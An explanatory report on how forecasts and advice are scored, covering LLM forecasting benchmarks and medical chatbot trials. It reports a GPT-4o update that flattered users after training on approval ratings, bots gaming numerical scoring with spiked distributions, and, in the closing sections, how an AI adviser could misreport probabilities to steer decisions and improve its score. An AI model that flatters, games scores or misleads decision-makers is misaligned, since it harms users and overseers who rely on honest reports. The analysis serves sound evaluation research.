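When two systems each score better for some users, an evaluator can plot their scores for every kind of user. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this plot a Murphy diagram. For forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the horizontal axis is the user's cost-loss ratio θ. A user who follows the forecast loses θ for each false alarm and 1 − θ for each miss, compared with perfect foresight. Each system's curve shows its average loss at each θ.

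For the two frost forecasts from earlier, 30% every night and 9% every night with frost on 3 nights out of 20, some points on the curves are:

| Cost-loss ratio | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every night | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.128 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| 9% every night | 0.043 | 0.135 | 0.128 | 0.113 | 0.090 |

The curves cross at 15%, so a grower can choose by checking whether their own ratio is above or below that. The Brier score is twice the area under the curve.

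Ehm and colleagues proved that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for such forecasts is a weighted average of the points on this curve. If one system's curve is never above another's, every proper score ranks that system at least as high as the other on the same data. If the curves cross, different proper scores will rank the systems differently, and the evaluator has to decide which users count most before ranking the systems.

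For point forecasts of the mean, the horizontal axis shows the value at which each user would act. Ehm and colleagues drew such a diagram for two methods of forecasting wind speed at a wind farm, with 95% confidence bands around the difference. The bands matter because curves based on few cases may cross, or fail to cross, by chance.

### Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination

An average can also hide why a system scored badly. Evaluators can split the average Brier score, or any other proper score, into three parts:

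average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The first step is to recalibrate the forecasts by replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened after similar forecasts, while keeping the forecasts in the same order. Miscalibration is how much this improves the score. Uncertainty is the score for always forecasting the event's overall frequency, and discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score.

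Suppose a third frost system says 60% on five nights, including all three with frost, and 30% on the other 15.

| | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every night | 0.1500 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| 9% every night | 0.1311 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| 60% or 30% | 0.1275 | 0.0675 | 0.0675 | 0.1275 |

The third system's Brier score is only slightly better than that of the 9% system, which doesn't distinguish between nights. But the third system's problem is easy to fix. A grower who learns to read its 30% as "almost no risk" would have forecasts with a Brier score of 0.06.

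*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that older methods sort forecasts into bins before splitting the score, so the result describes the binned forecasts instead of the originals. The method above avoids arbitrary bins, and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) shows that its parts add up exactly and are never negative. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses the method to plot miscalibration against discrimination for three forecasting systems at seven horizons. The plot summarises 21 results without ranking them.

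The recalibration uses the same outcomes as the evaluation, so it can be too optimistic in small samples like this one, which has only three frosts. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) gives this warning and also advises against pooling the parts across datasets, because uncertainty depends on how common the event is in each dataset.

### Testing whether the ranking is stable

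A ranking may depend on a few unusual weeks. Suppose Model A beats Model B by 1 point in each of nine weeks and loses by 12 in the tenth, so B wins by 3 points overall. An evaluator can test this result by repeatedly drawing ten weeks at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and ranking the models again each time. The tenth week is absent from about 35% of these draws (0.9¹⁰), and A then ranks first. B's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model.

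In a forecast hub, the evaluator should draw whole weeks with all their states and horizons, preferably in blocks of several consecutive weeks. Drawing scores individually would make the ranking look much more certain than it is, because neighbouring scores are related.

Averages in real evaluations can be just as fragile. Delphi found that the standard deviation of a model's influenza scores in 2024–25 was often larger than their mean, and warned against drawing too many conclusions from the overall scores. Bosse and colleagues removed a few clearly erroneous forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's total, because these influenced the averages too much. They wanted to isolate the effect of the logarithms, and say that an ordinary evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

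Resampling weeks from one season can't show how models would do in a different kind of season. Frutos and colleagues found that a median ensemble weighted by the previous six weeks' scores was the best of their national ensembles in 2023–24, with a WIS 9% below the ordinary ensemble's. The following season, the same method was the worst of the six weighted ensembles, with a WIS 8% above the ordinary ensemble's.

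### Whether to publish one number

Publishing a single headline number is useful because a contest needs a winner and an agency has to decide which forecast to show the public. If the organisers publish only a large scorecard, each team can advertise the row it won, and readers will combine the rows themselves, probably with less thought. Bosse and colleagues suggest that users could combine scores on several scales into a total, with explicit weights for the qualities they care about, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can then change them.

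The main objection to a total is that it looks like a measure of general ability. Someone who saw only JHU_IDD-CovidSP's rank on raw counts would not guess that it came sixth on the logarithms of those counts. A total can also put one system first and another second when the difference between them is smaller than the noise.

A headline number is much more credible if the organisers fix the rule before they see any results. Just four choices (raw or logarithmic counts, including or excluding national forecasts, a 70% or 75% threshold, and ordinary or geometric means) allow 16 different rankings. Someone who chooses among them after seeing the results can often find one that favours a preferred system, even without meaning to. The organisers can still publish the other rankings, each model's range of ranks under resampling, and the individual scores, so that users with different needs can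 apply their own weights.

An agency also doesn't have to use the forecast with the best total score. UMass-flusion had the best relative WIS in 2023–24, but the FluSight ensemble's relative WIS varied least between jurisdictions, and the ensemble beat the baseline in every one. An agency that has to issue forecasts for every state may reasonably prefer that consistency to a slightly better average. Frutos and colleagues similarly suggest keeping the unweighted median ensemble until one method wins more consistently. Some weighted ensemble beat it in every season they studied, but not always the same one.

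## Choosing questions for language models that forecast

An influenza hub has a natural list of targets, because a season covers a limited number of states and weeks. An evaluator who wants to know how well language models forecast in general has to pick a few hundred questions out of everything that might happen, and that choice can matter as much as the scoring formula. A system that is good at forecasting football results and bad at forecasting elections will look strong or weak depending on how many questions cover each.

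### How the benchmarks work

A forecasting benchmark needs a source of questions, opening and closing times for each question, a rule for deciding the answer, a score, and something to compare the systems with. Four current benchmarks all use questions about future events but differ in these choices.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses "market questions" from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and "dataset questions", which the institute generates from templates and public databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. Each round has 250 of each kind, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the institute's public data.

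Prophet Arena takes its events from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a given event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that every model receives the same news search results and prices. The benchmark therefore compares how well models use information rather than their ability to find it.

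FutureX adds new questions every week about the coming week. FutureEval, a tournament from the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives automated forecasters ("bots") 90 minutes to answer each question. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the same questions over three days, and the organisers hide the Pros' answers so that bots can't copy them.

| | Questions | Score | Compared with |
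|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Market and dataset questions, in equal numbers | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Superforecasters |
| Prophet Arena | 20 new Kalshi events a day | Brier score, calibration error, betting return | Market prices |
| FutureX | Multiple-choice, ranking and numerical | Rating from head-to-head results | Other systems |
| FutureEval | Yes/no, multiple-choice and numerical | Logarithmic score relative to other forecasters | Pros |

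### Standings in late 2026

In FutureEval's summer 2026 season, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the ten Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average score of −0.26 for the bots, where 0 is a tie. For a yes/no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros'. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 in spring 2026.

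Individual bots did less well than the team. Metaculus reported in *FutureEval Spring Results* that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring. In the summer, four Pros did. So whether AI systems have caught up with the best people depends partly on whether the evaluator compares teams or individuals. Adding bots doesn't always help a team. The summer's team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

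Results on ForecastBench are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model in October 2025. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, a system from the company Cassi AI led the models, and that this system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

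On August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, and three of the top five entrants were bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

The system Branchus ranked first on FutureX for three consecutive weeks in 2026, according to its developers (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving with Open Worlds*). Prophet Arena's detailed published results stop in October 2025, when GPT-5 had the best Brier score. The models tested there are now old, but the results still show how the choice of score changes a ranking.

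### What a yes/no question leaves out

Suppose two systems forecast next month's measles cases in a state. System D gives a 70% chance of 90 cases and a 30% chance of 110. System E gives a 70% chance of 60 cases and a 30% chance of 240.

| | Chance of more than 100 | Chance of more than 200 | CRPS if there are 110 cases | CRPS if there are 240 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 30% | 0% | 9.8 | 139.8 |
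| System E | 30% | 30% | 36.2 | 88.2 |

If the benchmark only has the question "Will there be more than 100 cases?", the two systems get the same Brier score whatever happens, even though a hospital would prepare for very different months depending on which system it used. Adding the question "Will there be more than 200 cases?" gives them different scores. If there are 240 cases, D's Brier score on that question is 1 and E's is 0.49. With a question at every threshold, the Brier scores would add up to the CRPS.

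Extra thresholds can also make systems look more alike than they are. If the benchmark includes "Will there be more than 10,000 cases?", every sensible system forecasts 0% and gets a perfect score. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes/no markets, or about 53 each. Yang and colleagues average the Brier scores within each event. If only two of an event's ten thresholds are in doubt, the gap between two models on that event shrinks to a fifth of what it would be on those two questions alone. The exchange's choice of thresholds therefore affects how much each event contributes to the ranking.

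Numerical questions avoid the choice of a threshold, but forecasters can exploit the format. Suppose a question asks how many planes an aircraft maker will deliver. The answer must be a whole number, but the organisers score it as a continuous quantity, by the probability density a forecast places on the outcome. A bot can put all its probability into narrow spikes at the whole numbers. Spikes a tenth of a unit wide have ten times the density of an even spread, which improves the logarithmic score by ln 10, or about 2.3, although the forecast is no better. Metaculus calls these "porcupine distributions" and converts such questions to a discrete format when it finds them. Only bots can easily produce these distributions, because they submit forecasts through software, whereas people have to draw theirs on a screen.

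Multiple-choice questions are a compromise. One FutureEval question asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. The options were first; second or third; fourth to tenth; and lower than tenth. A forecaster who expects third place can show that fifth is much more likely than fifteenth only through the cutoffs the organisers chose.

A question about a date usually appears in yes/no form, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026. Two systems may both give this a 20% probability while one puts most of the remaining probability on a filing in April and the other on no filing for years. Asking for a full distribution of dates would show this difference. But the event may not have happened when the organisers need to score the answers, so forecasters also have to give a probability that it happens after the last date on the scale,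 or never.

### Rankings by question type and topic

In the spring 2026 FutureEval season, the bot team lost to the Pros on yes/no questions (−2.51 over 63 questions) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02 over nine), but beat them on continuous numerical questions (+3.47 over 21). Metaculus advises against putting much weight on these differences because the samples are so small. A year earlier, the bots had lost on all three types.

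ForecastBench shows a larger difference between market and dataset questions. In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, but only two did on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that dataset questions suit language models because the answers depend on looking up large amounts of data and working out how often something usually happens, while market questions often concern one-off events. The two counts come from different leaderboards, though. New entries appear on the dataset board after about ten days and on the main board after 50, so some of the 17 could not yet be ranked on market questions.

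ForecastBench's overall score is the plain average of the market score and the dataset score. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, compared with 521 of their dataset questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

Chen and colleagues used their own questions about the next day's events to compare 23 systems. Each system combines a language model with software that directs the model's research. The table gives each system's result and rank.

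| System | Accuracy, choice questions | Brier score, choice questions | Relative WIS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8% (1st) | 0.351 (joint 12th) | 0.893 (9th) |
| Branchus with Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0% (2nd) | 0.331 (1st) | 0.900 (joint 10th) |
| Branchus with Qwen3.8-Max | 72.3% (joint 4th) | 0.336 (3rd) | 0.737 (1st) |
| MiroFlow with GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.5% (23rd) | 0.370 (21st) | 4.152 (23rd) |

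OpenClaw picked the right option most often but was joint 12th when scoring took its stated confidence into account. Its 0.8-point lead in accuracy is tiny. The reported percentages fit a set of 256 questions, so the lead would be two questions. The numerical results differ more. Branchus with Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of all 23 systems, but nine systems forecast numbers better. Someone who needs forecasts of quantities would learn little from the first two columns.

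Topic had less effect on the ranking of models in Prophet Arena. Sports made up 76% of its events, so Yang and colleagues rescored five models on a smaller set with equal shares of sports, entertainment, politics and other topics. The models stayed in the same order, but their scores changed a lot. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128, a change about three times as large as the original gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If those two models had answered different mixes of topics, the mix could easily have determined which looked better.

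### Probability scores and betting returns

Prophet Arena also calculates how much money a user would have made by betting on each model's forecasts. The calculation assumes the user spends $1 on every market, buying "Yes" contracts if the model's probability is above the market price and "No" contracts otherwise. An average return of 1 means breaking even. The ranks below are out of 24, counting 23 models and the market itself.

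| | Brier score | Rank | Average return on $1 (95% interval) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 6 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 ± 0.043 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 ± 0.093 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 ± 0.104 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 ± 0.058 | 14 |

Across the 23 models, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.15. DeepSeek-R1's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%, yet it ranked near the middle on returns, ahead of Grok-4. No model's average return reached 1.

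The difference arises because a bettor profits only by disagreeing with the market in the right direction. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an event has a true probability of 60% and the market price is 50 cents. One model forecasts 45% and another forecasts 90%. The first forecast is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.33. But it is below the market price, so the model bets on "No" and gets back 80 cents per dollar on average. The second forecast is much too high, but it is above the price, so that model bets on "Yes" and gets back $1.20.

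The stake is the same however much the model disagrees with the market. At a price of 50 cents, a model that forecasts 51% and one that forecasts 99% both spend $1 on "Yes". The payoff depends on the price, and the cheapest contracts pay the most when they win. A University of Chicago article about Prophet Arena describes a football match in which o3-mini estimated Toronto's chance of winning at 30%, while the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake. On average, such a bet would break even if the market's odds were right and return about 2.7 times the stake if o3-mini's were, but one match can't show which was right.

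A few wins like this make returns very noisy. Claude Opus 4.1's interval runs from 0.89 to 1.08, which covers the average returns of about half the other models. When Yang and colleagues divided each model's profit or loss by its variability, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first to 14th. So the low correlation between the two rankings comes partly from a real difference in what they measure and partly from luck, as with the M6 contest's forecasting and investment ranks.

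The Brier score is more useful to someone who needs a probability and has no market to consult. Return is more relevant to someone who can already see the price and wants to know whether the model adds anything to it, but measuring return takes far more questions. The market's return in the table means little, because a forecaster who always agrees with the price has no reason to bet.

### Copying the market

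A model can also do well on market questions without any insight by repeating the market price. ForecastBench's main leaderboard includes systems that were given a market price for each question, recorded ten days before forecasts were due. The superforecasters saw prices too. Dominus calculated the score a system would get by submitting that price unchanged.

The calculation uses the formula behind the leaderboard's "Brier Index", on which higher is better:

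Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(d + C))

Here d is the average difference between the forecaster's Brier score and that of the market price on the due date, and C is the market's average Brier score across all the questions. In August 2026, C was 0.077. A forecaster who matched the due-date price would have d = 0 and an index of 72.3. Copying the older price that forecasters saw would give 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both improved on the market price. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.9 or lower.

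In a stricter test, Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested. When tested individually, the superforecasters (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004) did significantly better than the market. Dominus argues that testing them individually is fair because others had singled them out beforehand. The market is hard to beat in this test because the price used is from the due date, which reflects ten more days of news than the price in the prompt.

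The institute tested models on the same questions with and without the market price. The median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than the 50 for always answering 50%. The price therefore accounts for most of these models' apparent skill on market questions, and they would have scored even higher by submitting it unchanged.

A close match between a model's forecasts and market prices doesn't prove that the model copied them. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, points to a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. But two well-informed forecasters will also agree most of the time, particularly when half the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's own judgement should withhold the price and block the model from looking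 it up. One who wants to know if the model improves on the market should provide the price and publish the score that a forecaster would get by copying it. The institute publishes a separate leaderboard that excludes models that saw the price.

### Questions that resolve soon and clearly

Organisers need answers within weeks or months, so they favour questions that resolve quickly. FutureX covers the following week, and Chen and colleagues' own questions cover the following day. Good Judgment objects that results on short-term questions support only limited conclusions about forecasting in general. A model may forecast next week's share price well mainly by relying on how much prices usually move in a week, which helps less with a question about the next decade.

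At very short horizons, access to news matters more than judgement. Yang and colleagues found that several models beat Kalshi's prices when the event was far off, but the market overtook them as the event approached because traders absorbed breaking news faster. They therefore excluded forecasts made less than three hours before an event resolved. Whether models appear to beat the market could depend on whether an evaluator scores only the earliest forecasts or only those from the last day.

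Scoring questions as soon as they resolve can introduce bias. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by December 31?", and each event has a 20% chance of happening. By the end of June, ten of the events have happened and those questions have resolved "Yes", but no question can resolve "No" until the deadline passes.

| | Brier score at the end of June (10 resolved) | Brier score at the end of December (100 resolved) |
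|---|---|---|
| System that always says 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| System that always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.65 |

In June the reckless system looks nearly perfect. The organisers can prevent this by scoring all questions with the same deadline together, once every one of them has closed. The wait can be long. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered for ForecastBench in July 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later.

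Organisers also prefer questions with clear answers, and drop those that turn out not to have one. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. This is reasonable, since nobody can score an ambiguous outcome, but benchmarks therefore under-represent the messy questions people often want forecasts on, such as whether a ceasefire is really holding.

### Why past questions leak answers

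Evaluators don't have to wait for outcomes if they use questions that have already resolved. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for example, draws 3,000 yes/no questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. A model may remember events from before its training cutoff instead of forecasting them, so the paper compares scores by when events happened relative to each model's cutoff.

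Models also differ in which events they remember. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 Kalshi events from before their cutoffs. The models recalled entertainment results most reliably and were poor on weather, where a question might concern one city's temperature on one day. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember, while almost everything Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to remember about politics and weather was false. On a benchmark of past questions, memory would therefore help some models more than others, and would help more on some topics than on others.

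A model that can search the web may find the answer to a question, whatever its training cutoff. Even a page first published before the event may contain the answer if someone updated it afterward. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If an evaluator in 2026 collects only resolved questions, and one of them is whether something will happen by 2040, the answer must be "Yes", because a "No" could not be known until 2040.

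Questions about future events avoid all three leaks, but nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions because the web will have changed. Prophet Arena's organisers partly solve this by recording the sources and prices that every model received.

### When systems answer different questions

A live benchmark keeps adding questions and systems, so a system that enters in 2026 can't answer the questions from 2024. The superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench come from a single round in July 2024, and current models have answered none of its questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that comparing current models with the superforecasters is therefore partly extrapolation. It also points out that the superforecasters had little time for many questions and had never seen the dataset questions' format, which developers can now study in advance.

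The institute adjusts scores for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a forecaster gets credit for beating the market and not for drawing easy questions. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, where the true ranking was known, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

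This adjustment works perfectly only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that it isn't. The average forecaster does best against the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions favours the forecaster. The effect was negligible in the most important case, where correcting the superforecasters' result for their mix of prices changed their lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

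The published index can still mislead anyone who compares values from different dates. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and the outcomes hadn't changed. Newer questions had been harder for the market, which raised C in the formula. Everyone's index uses the same C on a given day, so the ranking isn't affected. But comparing the superforecasters' 80.3 in April with Cassi's 76.6 in August would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were ahead.

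Metaculus accounts for question difficulty by scoring each forecaster relative to the others on the same question. It ranks bots by the sum of these scores rather than the average, so that bots gain from answering more questions. In the spring, the average score of a bot called futuresearch would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Using the sum makes it harder for a bot to rank highly by getting lucky on a few questions, but it also penalises good bots that entered late or broke down.

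Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers should find out how far this extends to other kinds of questions. One of his examples is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast of what would have followed their victory. If they win, nobody can check the forecast of the effect, because that would require knowing how likely a crash would have been had they lost.

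## Scoring systems that give advice

Advice is hard to score for the same reason as a conditional forecast. If a chatbot tells someone with a sudden, severe headache to go to hospital and the doctors find nothing wrong, nobody learns what would have happened with different advice. The person may also ignore the advice, misread it, or never mention the most important symptom, and the advice itself may change the outcome.

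### What an evaluator could score

An evaluator could score at least five things about the chatbot's answer.

| Target | Possible measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | Exam questions with known answers | Whether the system gets the right information from the user |
| Expert opinion of the text | Doctors' criteria for a good reply | What the user understands and does |
| User approval | Ratings after the conversation | Errors that users can't recognise |
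| The user's decision | Agreement with the choice doctors would make | Whether that choice was best for this person |
| The eventual outcome | Health some weeks later, with and without the advice | Which part of the advice helped or harmed |

The last two are closest to what the user cares about, but they are harder to measure. Suppose good advice halves the risk of serious harm from 2% to 1%. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, by a standard formula. If the same advice raises the share of people who make the right decision from 43% to 53%, a trial would need about 390 people in each group to detect that with the same probability.

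Cost-loss and allocation scores assume that the user follows the forecast exactly. With a chatbot, that assumption is what most needs testing.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, scores a system's replies by expert standards. It contains 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, doctors wrote criteria for judging the reply, such as whether it tells the user to seek emergency care, and gave each criterion positive or negative points. A language model then checks which criteria the reply meets. This method can test skills that an exam can't, such as asking for missing information. But the system writes only the last reply in a conversation that is already written, and no patient reads that reply or acts on it.

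### A trial of medical advice from chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with such replies. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient in one or two scenarios.

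The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
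| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition came up in the user's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User listed a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the best course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The chatbot users did worse at naming relevant conditions; the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

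The table shows that relevant conditions were lost at two points. First, they came up less often in conversations than when the models saw the full scenario, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, even when a relevant condition came up, many users didn't list it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

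The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The three models also rank differently depending on the target. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions when tested alone, Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed the most relevant conditions on average. The differences on the last two measures are within the margin of error, so the trial can't establish which model is best for users, but it does show that the models' scores when tested alone predicted users' results poorly.

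Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the users' results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the scenarios' medical conditions, taken from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% in the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, choosing the best course of action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their results also varied too little, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did.

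The trial is a limited guide to today's chatbots because its participants were reading about symptoms they didn't have and its data come from autumn 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge, which should help with choosing a course of action, where the older models were right only 56% of the time on average. It would help less with naming conditions, where the older models were already right 95% of the time. Newer models may also ask users better questions, but only a trial with users can show whether this is enough.

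AI advice has helped in other settings. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI assistant. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. The assistant checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, so it did not depend on a worried patient knowing what to ask. The share of patients who later said they felt better did not clearly differ between the two groups. An evaluator would therefore report a benefit after scoring clinicians' decisions, but inconclusive evidence after scoring patient outcomes.

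### User approval as a target

Approval is the cheapest of the five targets to collect, since users rate replies for free. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

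Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The favourable user test was weak evidence of good advice because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to produce.

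Users also rate advice before they know how it turned out. Someone with a brain haemorrhage may be pleased to hear that rest will help, while another user may be annoyed by sensible advice that led to an unnecessary night in hospital. A confident tone can influence users too. One participant in the medical trial explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Approval can't show whether the advice was right, but it is still worth measuring because people are unlikely to follow advice they find rude or confusing.

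### Why an adviser may prefer a predictable failure

Scoring the outcome creates a different problem if the adviser influences which action people take. Suppose a health agency can run only one of two vaccination campaigns. An adviser knows that campaign A has a 60% chance of success and campaign B has a 10% chance. The agency asks for both probabilities, runs the campaign with the higher one, and gives the adviser a Brier score on the forecast for that campaign.

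| What the adviser reports | Campaign run | Chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

Lower scores are better, so the adviser gains by lying about A. The agency runs the worse campaign and never tests the lie. Checking calibration wouldn't expose the lie either, because if the adviser did this many times, the campaigns the agency ran would succeed 10% of the time, as the adviser had said.

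The Brier score is proper, but that guarantees honesty only when the report doesn't affect which outcome the evaluator sees. As *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains, an agency taking advice makes only one decision, so it can observe an outcome from only one of the distributions the adviser described. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast of them scores 0.1 on average, while an honest forecast for an action that is certain to end badly scores 1, so the adviser can score higher by recommending the bad action.

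An AI system could behave this way without any intention to deceive. If a developer trains many versions and keeps those with the best scores, the developer will tend to keep versions that steer people toward predictable outcomes.

### Randomising some decisions

One remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) identifies which scores make honest reporting the best strategy for a given way of choosing actions. The simplest such score divides the score for an action by the probability that the agency would choose it.

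Suppose the agency runs the campaign with the higher reported chance 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If it runs the less likely campaign, it divides the Brier score by 0.1, which makes it ten times as large. The division exactly cancels the effect of the campaign's probability on the adviser's expected score:

0.9 × (score for one campaign / 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for the other / 0.1) = sum of the two scores

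An honest adviser expects a score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever campaign is more likely to be chosen, so steering the choice no longer helps. A false report about A now worsens the expected score. Reporting 5%, for example, raises it to 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63.

To keep the adviser honest, the agency must sometimes run the campaign it thinks is worse, which lowers its overall chance of success from 60% to 55%. If it ran the worse campaign only 1% of the time, its chance of success would be 59.5%, but it would have to multiply that campaign's score by 100. If campaign B then unexpectedly succeeded, the adviser's score would be 81, and this one unlucky result would outweigh hundreds of ordinary scores.

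The agency must also draw lots as promised. Once it hears that A is much better, it will be tempted to simply run A, and an adviser who expects this can go back to steering the decision. Few governments, for example, would draw lots over whether to close schools in a pandemic. Randomising is therefore most practical for frequent, low-stakes decisions, or where experts don't know which option is better.

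### Giving the adviser a share in the result

If the agency insists on always taking the action that looks best, it can reward the adviser for success as well as accuracy. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm devised a score of this kind, which Chen and Kash derive as a special case of their own. If p is the reported chance of success for the chosen action, the adviser receives

- 2p − p² if the action succeeds
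- −p² if it fails.

Higher scores are better. The formula is equivalent to giving 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure, then subtracting the Brier score. An honest adviser who gets the agency to run campaign A has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. Steering the agency to B lowers the expected score to 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. Exaggerating A's chance of success to 90% lowers it to 0.27, so the adviser has no reason to oversell A either.

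However, the score doesn't reward accuracy about the action that the agency rejects. The adviser could report any figure below 60% for campaign B and expect the same score of 0.36. The agency can trust the recommendation and the forecast for A, but it shouldn't use the two figures to work out how much better A is.

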